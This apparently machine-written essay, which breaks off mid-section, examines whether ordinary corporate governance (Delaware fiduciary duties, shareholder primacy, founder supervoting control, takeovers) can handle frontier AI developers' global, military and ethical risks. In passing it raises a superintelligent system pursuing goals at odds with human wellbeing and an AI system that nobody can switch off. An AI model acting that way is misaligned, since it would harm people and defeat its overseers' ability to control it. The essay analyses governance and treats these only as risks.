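# Whether conventional corporate governance is adequate for technologies with global, military and ethical stakes

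## Conventional corporate governance and the three kinds of stakes

Corporate governance is the system of rules and practices for directing and controlling a company. In most large American companies, shareholders elect a board of directors, the board oversees the managers, and everyone involved judges success mainly by shareholders' returns. Legislators and judges developed this conventional system with railways, manufacturers and retailers in mind. It now also covers frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

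People disagree about whether conventional corporate governance is adequate for advanced AI, which could harm people worldwide, shift military power between states, or settle moral questions for people who own no shares in the company developing it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic adopted unusual structures because their founders doubted that the profit motive could keep the risks of their own products in check. Others think an ordinary company is adequate if the law outside it is strong. The ordinary structure itself requires surprisingly little of directors.

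### How an ordinary Delaware company works

About two thirds of the five hundred largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs their internal affairs wherever they do business. Delaware's statute gives the board, rather than the shareholders, authority over the company. Shareholders elect the directors and vote on mergers, changes to the charter, and proposals from other shareholders, most of which are only advisory.

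Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), the document that Google's parent company sends to shareholders before its annual meeting, describes how shareholders use their basic means of control, the election of directors. Ten directors stood for one-year terms, and each needed a majority of the voting power present. A sitting director who falls short should offer to resign, but the rest of the board may refuse the resignation, so losing the vote does not necessarily remove a director.

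Directors owe the company and its shareholders two fiduciary duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and pay proper attention before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own and to act in good faith. Courts find a breach of care only where directors were grossly negligent. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court held Trans Union's directors liable for approving the company's sale after a two-hour meeting, with no written study of what it was worth. The legislature responded the next year by letting companies write into their charters that directors owe shareholders no damages for mere carelessness, and most large companies have done so. Many also cover their directors' legal costs. Alphabet, for example, indemnifies its directors and executives as far as Delaware law permits.

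Under the business judgment rule, when shareholders challenge a decision, judges presume that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that the decision served the company. Unless the shareholders can rebut that presumption, for example by showing a conflict of interest, they lose, however badly things turned out. The rule exists partly because judges are poor at second-guessing business decisions, and partly because directors who feared being judged in hindsight would turn down risks that shareholders want them to take. An investor with small holdings in hundreds of companies can absorb the failure of one, and so wants each of them to take risks whenever the odds are good. This reasoning works less well when the risk falls on outsiders, because they hold no portfolio whose other gains could make up for a catastrophe.

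The duty of oversight deals with what directors fail to notice. It comes from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal referral fees to doctors. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings information about legal compliance to the board. He also warned that such claims are among the hardest to win. Delaware's Supreme Court later made oversight part of the duty of loyalty, so a charter clause excusing carelessness does not cover it. Plaintiffs have to show that the directors set up no reporting system at all, or that they had one and knowingly ignored the information it provided.

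For years, almost no shareholder lawsuit accusing directors of failing to oversee their company survived even the first stage. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that such a suit could. Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company had safety manuals, and its managers received inspection reports. But the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no procedure for managers to report problems to the board. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead because food safety was the central compliance risk for a company that made only ice cream. By the same reasoning, the directors of a frontier AI developer would presumably need a channel for receiving reports of dangerous model behaviour.

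That gives outsiders only limited help. Oversight claims are mostly about breaking the law, so a plaintiff has little basis for one when no law forbids the harm. *Marchand* was also a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company, so the families of the dead had to rely on ordinary injury law. Michael Siebecker raises another problem in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Corporate Governance Paradigm for the AI Revolution*. He argues that duties of care and loyalty presuppose transparency and deliberation, while AI systems often reach results that the people deploying them cannot explain. He is mainly concerned with companies that hand their own decisions to AI, but the problem also applies to a developer's board, which could receive every report on time and be unable to tell which ones matter.

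Limited liability shapes what shareholders want from the board. Shareholders can lose only the price of their shares. This lets strangers pool their money without investigating one another, and stock markets could hardly work otherwise. It also limits how much of the damage from a disaster the owners bear. Suppose a company worth $50 billion is considering a product that has a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is only 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million. Purely as investors, they should favour the product at any expected profit above $500 million. Insurance requirements and criminal law can narrow this gap, but directors' duties do not, because directors owe them to the company and its shareholders.

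The last mechanism of conventional governance is the takeover. A bidder who thinks managers are wasting a company's potential can offer shareholders more than the market price, buy a majority and replace the board. The threat alone keeps managers attentive to the share price. Boards may defend against a bid, but Delaware judges examine whether the defence is proportionate to the threat. Once directors decide to sell control for cash, they must seek the best price available. A company's other commitments are therefore weakest when it is for sale. Takeover pressure is one source of what the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call amoral drift, companies' tendency to shed social commitments.

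### Shareholder primacy and the room it leaves

Shareholder primacy is the view that directors should run a company for its shareholders' financial benefit, within the law. The economist Milton Friedman gave its best-known statement in a 1970 New York Times essay, *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*. He argued that an executive is an employee of the owners and should do what they want, which is usually to make as much money as possible while keeping to the law and to ethical custom.

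Much of Friedman's essay is about authority, though people tend to remember it as a defence of greed. He argued that an executive who spends company money on a social cause is in effect taxing shareholders, customers or staff and deciding how to spend the tax. Nobody elected the executive to do either, and Friedman thought both were jobs for a government. The argument is strong against a handful of executives deciding for themselves what is good for humanity. But it depends heavily on a government being able to do the job, and it is much weaker where no government has the knowledge or the reach.

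The clearest judicial statement of the doctrine in Delaware is *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster controlled Craigslist, a classified advertisements website, and ran most of it free of charge as a service to local communities. The auction company eBay owned 28.4% of the shares. When eBay started a competing site, the two men adopted a poison pill, which makes it ruinously expensive for an investor to increase their stake. They defended it as a way to protect the site's culture, even after their deaths. Chancellor William Chandler struck the pill down. He reasoned that because they had chosen a for-profit corporation with an outside investor, they could not adopt a policy that openly refused to maximise its economic value for the stockholders.

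Chandler did not order Craigslist to charge for advertisements, however, and the two men kept control. If they had argued plausibly that the pill protected the company's long-run value, the court would have been much more likely to uphold it. In practice directors can justify nearly any choice this way, because a good reputation, loyal staff and the absence of a scandal are all worth money. The board of an AI company that delayed a model on safety grounds could point out that a disaster would ruin the company, and a Delaware judge would be very unlikely to disagree. Directors also may not knowingly have the company break the law, however profitable that would be.

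The claim that the law forces boards to put profit before safety is mostly wrong. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that Hart and Zingales count directors' mistaken belief in this claim among the causes of the problem. Director elections, takeovers and executive pay put more pressure on boards to favour profit. The only financial measure in Alphabet's executive pay programme is the total return on its shares compared with the other companies in the S&P 100. Its shares returned 203.65% over 2023 to 2025, above the 92nd percentile, so its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, received twice his target award, about 1.35 million shares. The board reasons that executives paid in stock will carefully assess risks to the company. They probably will, but being paid in stock gives them a reason to consider risks to other people only insofar as those risks also affect the company.

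Commitments that companies make at their own discretion are also easy to reverse. In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, endorsed a model in which companies consider workers, customers and communities as well as shareholders. A political backlash followed, and according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* many companies have since retreated from such commitments. Corporate law did not prevent them from doing so, and the people who would have benefited from the promises had no standing to enforce them.

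A nonprofit starts from a different place. It may earn a profit, sometimes a large one, and it may pay salaries, but it may not distribute the profit to the people who control it. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann named this the nondistribution constraint in 1980. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so nobody gets to choose its directors by virtue of having invested. Often the sitting directors pick their successors, and the state's attorney general is the main outsider with power to hold them to the charitable purpose. The price is that a nonprofit cannot sell shares, which is a serious handicap in a business that consumes tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips. (A public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, can sell them.)

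### Founder control

At three large AI developers, the founders hold supervoting shares, which give them more votes than their economic stake would. The people who put up most of the money are therefore not in charge, although arguments about AI companies often assume that shareholders are.

Alphabet has Class A shares with one vote each, Class B shares with ten, and Class C shares with none. On 6 April 2026 its co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, neither of whom is chief executive, held 27.4% and 25.3% of the votes. Together they had a majority of 52.7%, but each needed the other or outside support to win a vote. Investors who want equal voting put the pair's ownership at less than 11% of the company in *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a resolution on PRI's platform for responsible investors.

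Mark Zuckerberg alone can decide a majority shareholder vote at Meta. He holds 99.8% of the Class B shares and 60.8% of all votes, according to Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), but his economic stake is roughly 13%, according to PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. A proposal on this dual-class structure failed in 2026 with 26.5% of the vote, according to corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*. If Zuckerberg voted against it, as the board recommended, at least two thirds of the other votes were in favour.

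SpaceX, which became an AI developer when it acquired xAI in February 2026, goes further. It sold shares to the public in June, and its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put Elon Musk's share of the votes straight after the offering at 82.4%, or 82.3% if the banks selling the shares took their full allotment of extra stock. Musk's Class B shares alone elect a majority of the board. Only a vote of Class B holders can remove him as chief executive or chairman, so he can lose his job only by voting against himself, as a group of investors complained in a letter reported by Fortune (2026). The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk, quoted in the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, said such a provision is "not common", since boards usually keep the formal power to dismiss a chief executive. RTÉ reported that the company's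 rules also push shareholders' legal claims into arbitration and restrict where they can bring them. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) warned that people buying the ordinary shares would have "little or no voice" in how the company is run.

According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic has since gone public with its own version, a single founder share that carries 50.1% of general votes.

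Shareholder control is different from founder control. Under shareholder control, votes are roughly proportional to money invested, so dispersed investors can replace the board and a bidder can buy them out. Under founder control, many people supply the capital but one or two make the decisions, no hostile bid can succeed, and the annual election is a formality. Both have the same legal structure, with a board, fiduciary duties and a business judgment rule. But arguments that shareholders push a company towards recklessness, or that they will restrain it, need a good deal of adjustment before they apply to founder-controlled companies such as Meta or SpaceX.

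Founder control is not obviously worse for the public than ordinary shareholder control. Hart and Zingales list dual-class shares among the ways in which a founder can preserve a company's social commitments, but the same shares protect a founder who has none. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholder activists who raised the issue at its annual meetings, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The voting record gives only weak support for the idea that ordinary shareholder control would have fixed the problem earlier. A 2026 proposal that linked executive pay to child safety won 3.4% of all votes, according to corpgov, or around a tenth of the votes that Zuckerberg does not hold. Some investors may have disliked the link to pay rather than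 the aim, but Zuckerberg did not override a majority of the other votes on that proposal.

### Global, military and ethical stakes

Global stakes are harms to people who are neither owners nor customers. An owner who dislikes what a company does can vote or sell, and a customer can go elsewhere. People living near a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had none of these options when gas escaped from it in December 1984 and killed thousands of them. Union Carbide, an American corporation, held just over half the shares in the Indian company that owned the plant. American courts sent the victims' claims to India, and in 1989 Union Carbide settled them for $470 million.

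Economists call a cost of this kind an externality, because it falls outside the company's accounts. AI could produce externalities that are not confined to any one place. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* mentions terrorism, disinformation and, at the extreme, a superintelligent system that pursues goals at odds with human wellbeing. The chapter acknowledges that the last of these may sound far-fetched. The difficulty arises even without superintelligence, because the victims of an AI-assisted attack would have no more say at the developer's annual meeting than the residents of Bhopal had at Union Carbide's.

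Military stakes are effects on the power of states. SpaceX is again an example, because Ukraine's army came to depend on its satellite internet network, Starlink, after the Russian invasion of 2022. Musk wrote in 2023 that he had refused an emergency request to activate Starlink as far as Sevastopol, the base of Russia's Black Sea fleet in occupied Crimea, because doing so would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Whether or not the decision was wise, a company executive made a choice that bore on the course of a war, and corporate law gave the governments concerned no recourse because the duties of care and loyalty were owed to SpaceX and its shareholders.

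Unlike the residents of Bhopal, states can push back. They legislate, issue licences and are often the biggest customer. SpaceX holds major contracts with the US Department of Defense, as the Miami Herald noted. According to the broker XTB, the company also reported more than $6 billion in multi-year US government contracts for Starshield, its satellite service for governments, in a single quarter of 2026. Where military power is involved, then, the worry is both that a company may defy a government with a better claim to decide and that it may willingly serve a government the rest of the world has reason to fear.

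Ethical stakes are value choices that no market price settles, such as which speech a platform should take down. Meta can use advertising revenue to work out what a rule costs, but not whether the rule is fair to the people it silences or to the people it exposes to abuse. In 2025, a shareholder proposal about hate on Meta's platforms won more than 46% of the votes that Zuckerberg did not cast, according to its proponents' calculation in ICCR's *Meta SEC Filing* (2026). The following year, a proposal on antisemitism and hate won 6.6% of all votes by corpgov's count, or between a sixth and a fifth of the votes outside his control. The two texts were not identical, so the drop is only suggestive, but moral opinion about online hate surely did not shift that much in a year.

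Part of the explanation may be that shareholder meetings are an odd place to raise moral questions. The sponsors at Meta presented hate on the platform as an unnecessary risk to the company and its shareholders. Investors have to be addressed in those terms, but they then answer a moral question as a financial one. Shareholders also disagree with one another. Alphabet's 2026 ballot, as Boardroom Alpha (2026) lists it, included requests for a report on politicised content moderation, a report on the risks to viewpoint diversity, and an assessment of AI-generated misinformation, all of which failed. Even if every share had carried one vote, the result would have reflected the values of people and funds in proportion to their wealth, and it is hard to see why that should decide what billions of users may read.

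A single decision can raise all of these problems. If an AI developer sells a model to an army, the sale affects the balance of power, may endanger civilians with no connection to either party, and commits the company to a view about when machines should help to kill.

In conventional corporate governance, managers answer to the board, the board answers to shareholders once a year, and a judge can step in if directors are disloyal. All of them act on behalf of the company and its owners, and a founder who holds most of the votes has the final say. People disagree about who should be able to overrule whom, and on whose behalf. Critics of shareholder control think the conventional arrangement gives the wrong people the final say. Defenders of the ordinary company would keep it and let legislators, regulators and courts overrule it from outside. Others would give the power to overrule the company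 to a nonprofit or a trust with a mission to protect, write that power into a new legal form for AI companies, or hand the company itself to the public or an international body.

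## The case that shareholder control fails

The argument against shareholder control is most persuasive when it assumes ordinary investors who are not callous and a board that serves them honestly and within the law. Even then, a company can do far more damage than it can pay for, and small shareholders have little reason to feel responsible for what it does. Competition penalises caution, and people outside the company never agreed to let its owners take risks with their lives.

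Most of the case against shareholder control predates AI. Critics start from an old problem in the economics of accidents, and the former Delaware chief justice Strine (2025) argues that the lessons of corporate experience still apply to challenges that seem new.

### Harm larger than the company

Suppose an AI developer is considering a project with a 99% chance of earning $10 billion and a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. Its shareholders can lose at most the $500 billion their shares are worth, because limited liability protects everything else they own.

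| | All goes well (99%) | Disaster (1%) | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shareholders | +$10 billion | −$500 billion | +$4.9 billion |
| Everyone else | 0 | −$4.5 trillion | −$45 billion |
| Society as a whole | +$10 billion | −$5 trillion | −$40.1 billion |

The shareholders should want the project, and a board that thinks only of them should approve it. Society should want the board to refuse.

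In these figures, the victims receive the company's entire $500 billion, so they bear $4.5 trillion rather than the full $5 trillion. In a real disaster, much of a technology company's value would vanish as customers and staff left, and a court could not give victims profits that the company would never make. If the whole $500 billion vanished, the victims would get nothing and society's expected loss would rise to $45.1 billion.

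The example also assumes that everyone knows the probabilities, that money can measure the harm, that investors care only about the average result, and that only shareholders benefit if all goes well. The last assumption is the most doubtful. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, the Delaware judge Laster (2024) observed that companies' research often benefits people who never pay for it. Society would break even if customers gained about $40.5 billion more than they paid, or four times the company's profit. A very useful AI system might well provide that much benefit. But shareholders would approve the project whether customers gained $400 billion or nothing, so their approval is very little evidence of whether the project is worth the risk.

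Leaving customers' gains aside, society should accept the project only if the chance of disaster is below 0.2%, while shareholders should accept it at anything up to almost 2%. If the chance is between those figures, a board does its job properly by approving a project that society should reject.

Boards regularly decide how much to spend on safeguards, and the gap between society's interests and shareholders' may matter more in these decisions than in a single choice about a catastrophic project, which boards seldom face. A safeguard that halved the chance of disaster would be worth about $25 billion to society and about $2.6 billion to shareholders. Another safeguard might leave the chance at 1% but limit the harm to $1 trillion. It would be worth $40 billion to society but nothing to shareholders, who would lose their whole investment in a disaster of either size.

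### Why decent shareholders accept a bad offer

The calculation assumes that shareholders care only about money, but most people also have ethical concerns. Milton Friedman argued that companies should make money and shareholders can spend their dividends on good causes. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, agree with him about charity, since a shareholder can give money away as easily as a company can. They disagree about harm that is hard to undo. Their example is Walmart's sale of high-capacity ammunition magazines. A shareholder who worries about mass shootings could donate her dividends to a gun control campaign, but it might be far more efficient for Walmart not to sell the magazines. The argument is stronger for an AI-assisted epidemic, because donations cannot reverse deaths.

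In their model a company chooses between a "clean" policy and a more profitable "dirty" one that harms outsiders. Each shareholder gives harm to others a weight λ between 0 and 1, where 0 means that she ignores it and 1 means that she counts it like a loss of her own. If she has to vote, she chooses clean when

$$\lambda > \frac{\text{extra profit from the dirty policy}}{\text{harm to outsiders}}$$

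But she applies this weight only where she feels responsible for the outcome, and a takeover can remove that feeling.

Suppose a company has a million shareholders who own one share each. Its shares are worth $100 while it keeps an expensive safety practice. Without the practice they would be worth $115, but outsiders would suffer $20 of harm per share, or $20 million in total. A bidder who wants to drop the practice offers $110 a share, a $10 premium. One shareholder has a λ of 0.8, so she counts the $20 of harm attached to her share as a $16 loss. If she alone decided, she would reject the offer.

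As one of a million shareholders, she might put the chance that her share decides the outcome at one in a million. The $16 she places on avoiding the harm then counts for less than two thousandths of a cent, so she takes the money, and so do the others. The bidder makes $5 million, the old shareholders make $10 million, and outsiders suffer the $20 million of harm, even if every shareholder would have voted against it.

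The bidder can make refusal harder still by promising to buy every share on offer, even if the bid fails, and to force out the remaining shareholders at $105 if it succeeds. Selling is then the better choice for each investor, whatever the others do. If the bid succeeds, she gets $110 instead of the $105 she would get by holding on. If it fails, she still has $110 and can buy her share back for $100.

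Nothing comparable pushes companies the other way. A well-meaning buyer would have to pay at least $115 a share for a dirty company whose shares would be worth only $100 once she had cleaned it up. She would lose $15 million, and every other well-meaning investor would rather she took that loss than take it themselves. Hart and Zingales therefore expect companies to drift in one direction, and they call the drift amoral because it does not require anyone to want the harm.

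Much of the argument depends on Hart and Zingales's assumption that a shareholder feels responsible for harm only in proportion to her holding. If she cared about the whole $20 million, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing it would still be worth $16 to her, and she would refuse the offer. Hart and Zingales acknowledge that someone who followed Kant's rule of acting only as she could want everybody to act would also refuse. They doubt that many investors are like this. In one experiment they cite, between 10% and 25% of households did not answer the door after a warning that a fundraiser might come. This is decent evidence that people avoid situations in which they would feel obliged to be generous, but avoiding a fundraiser is quite different from responding to a takeover bid.

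More seriously for the argument, takeovers no longer work this way. Hart and Zingales themselves call the unrestricted takeover market "a thing of the past" in the United States. Delaware's courts have made it very difficult to force out remaining shareholders at a much lower price, and poison pills in effect require a bidder to win a vote first. They think an investor reasons differently when she votes, because she imagines that her vote is the deciding one, the only case in which it matters. Activist investors, who buy a small stake and campaign to replace directors, also have to win votes.

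Shareholder votes can still depart from savers' moral views, because the people who cast the votes are mostly not the people whose money is at stake. Households held 80% of listed American shares when Friedman wrote in 1970. By a 2009 count that Hart and Zingales cite, they held 27%, and institutions such as pension funds held 60%. A fund manager who believes she must always vote for the higher return will do so even if her savers would be appalled. For a long time the rules also kept moral questions off the ballot. In 1951 a federal court allowed Greyhound to exclude a shareholder's proposal to desegregate its buses.

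Hart and Zingales propose polling shareholders on such questions and letting directors follow the result. Their argument only partly supports taking power away from shareholders, because they object to maximising the share price but would give shareholders more say. Five years later, their paper *The New Corporate Governance* (2022) reported a dramatic rise in shareholder engagement on environmental and social issues, some of it at the expense of market value.

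The $5 trillion project earns shareholders $4.9 billion on average and costs everyone else $45 billion. Under the voting rule, a shareholder who gives strangers' losses a weight of only 11% would vote against it. Shareholders with modest concern for others could therefore stop the project, but only if they were given a vote on it.

### What competition does to caution

If shareholders do vote no, a competitor may go ahead anyway, and the cautious company then loses customers, followed by investors and staff. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes how ChatGPT's release in November 2022 set off a race in Silicon Valley, with Microsoft investing $10 billion in its maker, OpenAI, within a few months. Investors can choose among developers and have an obvious reason to avoid one that has restricted itself. The Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita makes this point in an article that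 Matteo Gatti reviewed for the online legal scholarship journal Jotwell. Tallarita thinks even a perfectly drafted ban on pursuing profit would fail, because the company would raise much less money than competitors with vaguer commitments. Competitors could also hire its researchers, who would bring their knowledge and no longer be bound by the restrictions.

Hart and Zingales show that competition can weaken this case by reducing the profit a company gives up when it behaves well. Suppose a product costs $6 to make carelessly and $9 to make carefully. At a price of $12, a careful company gives up $3 of profit on each unit. If competition drives the price down to $7, the careful company has to close, but it gives up only the $1 per unit it could have earned by being careless. Shareholders with a conscience therefore have less to lose in a competitive market. Hart and Zingales acknowledge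 that managers and workers may care more about the company's survival than this reasoning allows. The public also benefits little if the careful companies close and the careless ones remain.

When two large companies compete and one is careful, the other can undercut it, take the whole market and perhaps do more harm than the careful company would have done. Hart and Zingales ask whether it is then acceptable to do something bad because others would do it anyway, but leave the question open.

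The company's effect on the overall risk depends largely on whether its project would replace its competitor's or proceed alongside it. If a project with a 1% chance of disaster replaces one with a 2% chance, the risk halves. If both go ahead and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster rises to nearly 3%. Developers who say they joined the race to make it safer are assuming they displace a more dangerous competitor, and every developer has an interest in believing this about itself.

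Competition rewards some kinds of care. A bank will pay more for a model that does not leak its customers' records, but it will not pay much for a lower chance of an epidemic on another continent. Competition therefore erodes the precautions that buyers cannot see or do not benefit from, including most of those that protect outsiders.

### Who authorised the shareholders?

Even shareholders who were generous, well informed and free of competitors would be making decisions for people who never chose them. Friedman's complaint that nobody elected executives to spend company money on social causes also applies to an executive who exposes other countries to a 1% chance of catastrophe. It applies too to shareholders who vote to supply an army with a model, or to withhold it, and so alter the security of countries that have no vote at the meeting.

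Taken literally, this argument would make most business illegitimate. Nobody elected the people who built the first railways or car factories, and ordinary companies impose small risks on strangers every day. The usual answer is that the law gives companies permission to impose these risks. Legislators decide which risks are acceptable, courts award compensation to the injured, and shareholders need no mandate of their own as long as they stay within the rules.

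That answer is convincing for a car factory, but much less so when the harm would fall in countries whose legislators have no authority over the company, or would be too large for any court to compensate. Even then, the complaint does not establish that someone else should own the company, since it could equally support stronger laws and treaties.

### What Carter and Tallarita learned from OpenAI

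Some recent criticism draws on the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to take him back within a week. Carter (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, identifies three failures in how AI companies govern themselves: boards cannot properly hold managers to account, the need for enormous amounts of capital distorts the balance of power, and nobody can enforce a company's safety commitments once they conflict with commercial pressure.

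The need for capital adds to the critics' case. If only a few investors can supply the tens of billions of dollars a developer needs, they have leverage whatever the voting rules are. But OpenAI is an odd example of shareholder control failing, because a nonprofit controlled it at the time. Carter says that both traditional and hybrid companies have failed, and proposes a new legal form with two boards. The diagnosis applies to building expensive and dangerous technology with private money, whether or not a conventional company does it.

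*AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (Tallarita, 2023) draws five lessons and "one dire warning" from the same events. According to the governance magazine Board Agenda, Tallarita argues that a company with a serious social purpose has to constrain its executives as well as its investors. He also doubts that anyone has yet designed a structure that can withstand amoral drift. Making directors independent of investors is not enough, because it removes a reason to chase profit without giving them a reason to pursue safety. He suggests outside scrutiny of board decisions and incentives tied to the social goal. He sees more hope in making safety profitable than in suppressing the profit motive.

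Jotwell's review explains that independence falls short because takeover threats and pay tied to the share price keep boards working for investors, while no comparable monitoring or rewards keep them working for safety. Gatti adds that the lawyers who draft a company's rules work for managers or investors, so nobody involved in the drafting represents the public.

Tallarita's remaining lesson is that AI companies should look for "cognitive distance" when choosing directors, meaning the difference between how developers and outsiders see the risks of AI. According to Board Agenda, he thinks both the board that dismissed Altman, which contained many AI experts, and the more business-minded board that replaced it may have had too little of it. He also wants boards to reward directors who put in the time and argue openly.

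This advice is sensible but has an obvious drawback. A director who thinks unlike the developers is less likely to share their blind spots, but she may also be less able to tell when their reassurances are wrong. A mixed board could help if the outsiders have their own staff to test what the insiders tell them. Even an ideal board would face the pressures from investors and competitors that Tallarita describes. He warns that a board's power to decide what happens in unforeseen circumstances is useless if those circumstances include an AI system that nobody can switch off, so he ultimately looks to governments.

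### Diversified investors, reputation and directors' discretion

Defenders of shareholder control answer the $5 trillion example by pointing out that most big shareholders are funds that own a little of almost everything. If one company severely damages the economy, their other holdings lose value, so the funds have a financial reason to prevent it.

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, sued to make this idea law. Institutions held 75% of Meta's publicly traded Class A shares in June 2023. He argued that the directors owed duties to these investors as owners of the whole market, and breached those duties when they raised Meta's profits at the economy's expense. Laster dismissed the suit in April 2024. He held that Delaware directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company, although a company can write a broader duty into its charter.

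Investors have this incentive even though the law does not enforce it. In the $5 trillion example, diversified shareholders gain $4.9 billion on average from the project, while outsiders lose $45 billion. If more than about 11% of the outsiders' losses fell on other companies in the shareholders' portfolios, the shareholders would do better to stop the project. A cyberattack that shut down banks and power grids across the rich world could easily push the share above that level. These investors also have reason to dislike reckless races, since a fund that owns two competitors gains little when one takes customers from the other. The drawback, as Hart and Zingales note, is that common owners may also profit when competitors stop competing on price.

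The best evidence on whether such investors act on this incentive is about climate change. *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita, 2023) gives reasons to expect that they will do little. Funds have limited power over companies that are private or have a dominant owner. In an index of 253 listed coal, oil and gas companies, he estimates that companies whose insiders hold more than 5% of the shares make up two thirds of the total. Funds also bear only part of the harm. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's people but account for only 8% of the revenues of companies in BlackRock's thirty largest exchange-traded funds. Losses to consumers and small businesses do not show up in a portfolio of large companies.

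He adds that markets discount the future at about 7% a year, while most experts favour 1% to 3% for climate damage. At 7%, $100 of harm fifty years away counts as about $3.40 today, compared with about $37 at 2%. This weakens the case for relying on investors to prevent climate damage more than the case for relying on them to prevent AI harm, if the AI harm is only a few years away.

Tallarita's other objections apply fairly well here. Diversified investors have a motive to prevent some disasters, but they often lack the votes at the companies that matter most. Founders hold most of the votes at Meta, SpaceX and Alphabet. The motive is also limited, since an AI-assisted epidemic that mainly killed poor people might barely reduce a portfolio's value. Tallarita adds that one manager may run dozens of funds with conflicting interests, and a technology fund could lose from a slowdown that would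 benefit a whole-market fund. *A Hard Look at Portfolio-Focused Stewardship* (Rose, 2024) questions whether even financially motivated diversified investors would come out ahead, given the practical obstacles.

Concern for reputation is a more familiar check on companies. When Martin Shkreli's company Turing raised the price of the drug Daraprim fifty-fold, he claimed that Delaware law required him to maximise his shareholders' return. Hart and Zingales reply that he could easily have refused to raise the price, because the damage to Turing's reputation would have been a good legal excuse, and that damage did turn out to be disastrous. The case shows that damage to its reputation can hurt a company, but the prospect of it did not stop Shkreli from raising the price.

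Reputation also protects people only if outsiders learn of the harm. McRitchie's complaint drew on press reports, based on internal documents that a whistleblower had disclosed, that Meta's own research linked Instagram to worse body image among one in three teenage girls. Laster accepted these claims as true only for the purpose of ruling on the motion to dismiss. If they are accurate, Meta's reputation could do little to protect those girls while the research stayed inside the company. For the very largest harms, reputation adds nothing to the calculation, because the $500 billion that shareholders lose already includes the loss of every customer who would leave.

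CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) finds the result in McRitchie's case unsurprising, but raises the concern that the opinion's broad wording casts doubt on a board's freedom to voluntarily reduce harm to outsiders. In practice, a cautious board could still argue that it was protecting the company, because the project in the $5 trillion example is bad for shareholders too once the chance of an AI catastrophe exceeds about 2%, and nobody can measure that chance to within a percentage point.

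The critics' other objections still apply even if directors are free to be careful. Shareholders can replace directors who use that freedom, and a competitor can overtake the company.

### Founders, nonprofits and states

The argument about harm larger than the company holds up best against these replies, at least for disasters that mostly spare other large companies. The competition argument also holds up for precautions that customers do not pay for. The argument about authority applies wherever the law cannot reach. The takeover argument is the weakest today and the only one that depends on having many small shareholders.

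A founder with a majority of the votes can block a hostile takeover and accept lower profits for longer than a conventional board could, though she still needs capital and staff. She can hardly tell herself that her decision makes no difference. With most of her fortune in one company, she may fear its ruin more than a fund that owns a thousand companies would. But once the harm the company causes exceeds its value, further harm costs her nothing as an investor, and she has less financial reason than the fund to protect the rest of the economy. Her authority over outsiders is, if anything, weaker than that of a million shareholders, because she is one person.

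A nonprofit has no shares for a bidder to buy, and its directors cannot keep the $10 billion for themselves, which removes a strong temptation. But the nonprofit still would not have $5 trillion to compensate victims, and its directors may accept larger risks than an investor would if they are convinced their technology will save millions of lives. A nonprofit that wants to stay at the frontier also has to compete for the same money and researchers as companies do. Directors who choose their own successors have no mandate from the public either.

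States can raise taxes to pay for a disaster, and elected governments, unlike shareholders, have a mandate from their citizens. But states also race one another, often for higher stakes than market share, and the foreigners they put at risk cannot vote in their elections. After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, fallout spread across much of Europe, and the Soviet Union paid the other affected countries nothing.

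## The case for ordinary companies under strong outside law

Supporters of conventional corporate governance mostly accept that shareholders will sometimes want a company to put strangers at risk. They think legislators should ban the dangerous product or make it unprofitable, so that even directors who care only about returns will avoid it. The board would still pursue returns for shareholders, but within limits set by the public. Many of them want much stricter laws than companies face today, and they distrust boardroom reform partly because they expect it to delay those laws.

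### Directors who serve everyone

Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, argue against having directors weigh the interests of workers, customers, communities and the environment alongside those of shareholders. In a mild version of the idea, directors look after these groups because doing so is profitable, which Bebchuk and Tallarita regard as shareholder primacy under a new name. In a bolder version, the groups' welfare matters for its own sake, but directors must decide which groups count and how much, and nothing obliges them to be generous to these groups.

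Chief executives' pay gives them little reason to look after workers, customers or the environment. Bebchuk and Tallarita looked at twenty companies whose chief executives sat on the board of the Business Roundtable, the association that endorsed the stakeholder model in 2019. On average, 91% of a chief executive's pay depended on performance, but only three of the companies tied any of it to a measured result for those groups or the environment. At Marriott, employee satisfaction affected 1% of the chief executive's pay and guest satisfaction 2%.

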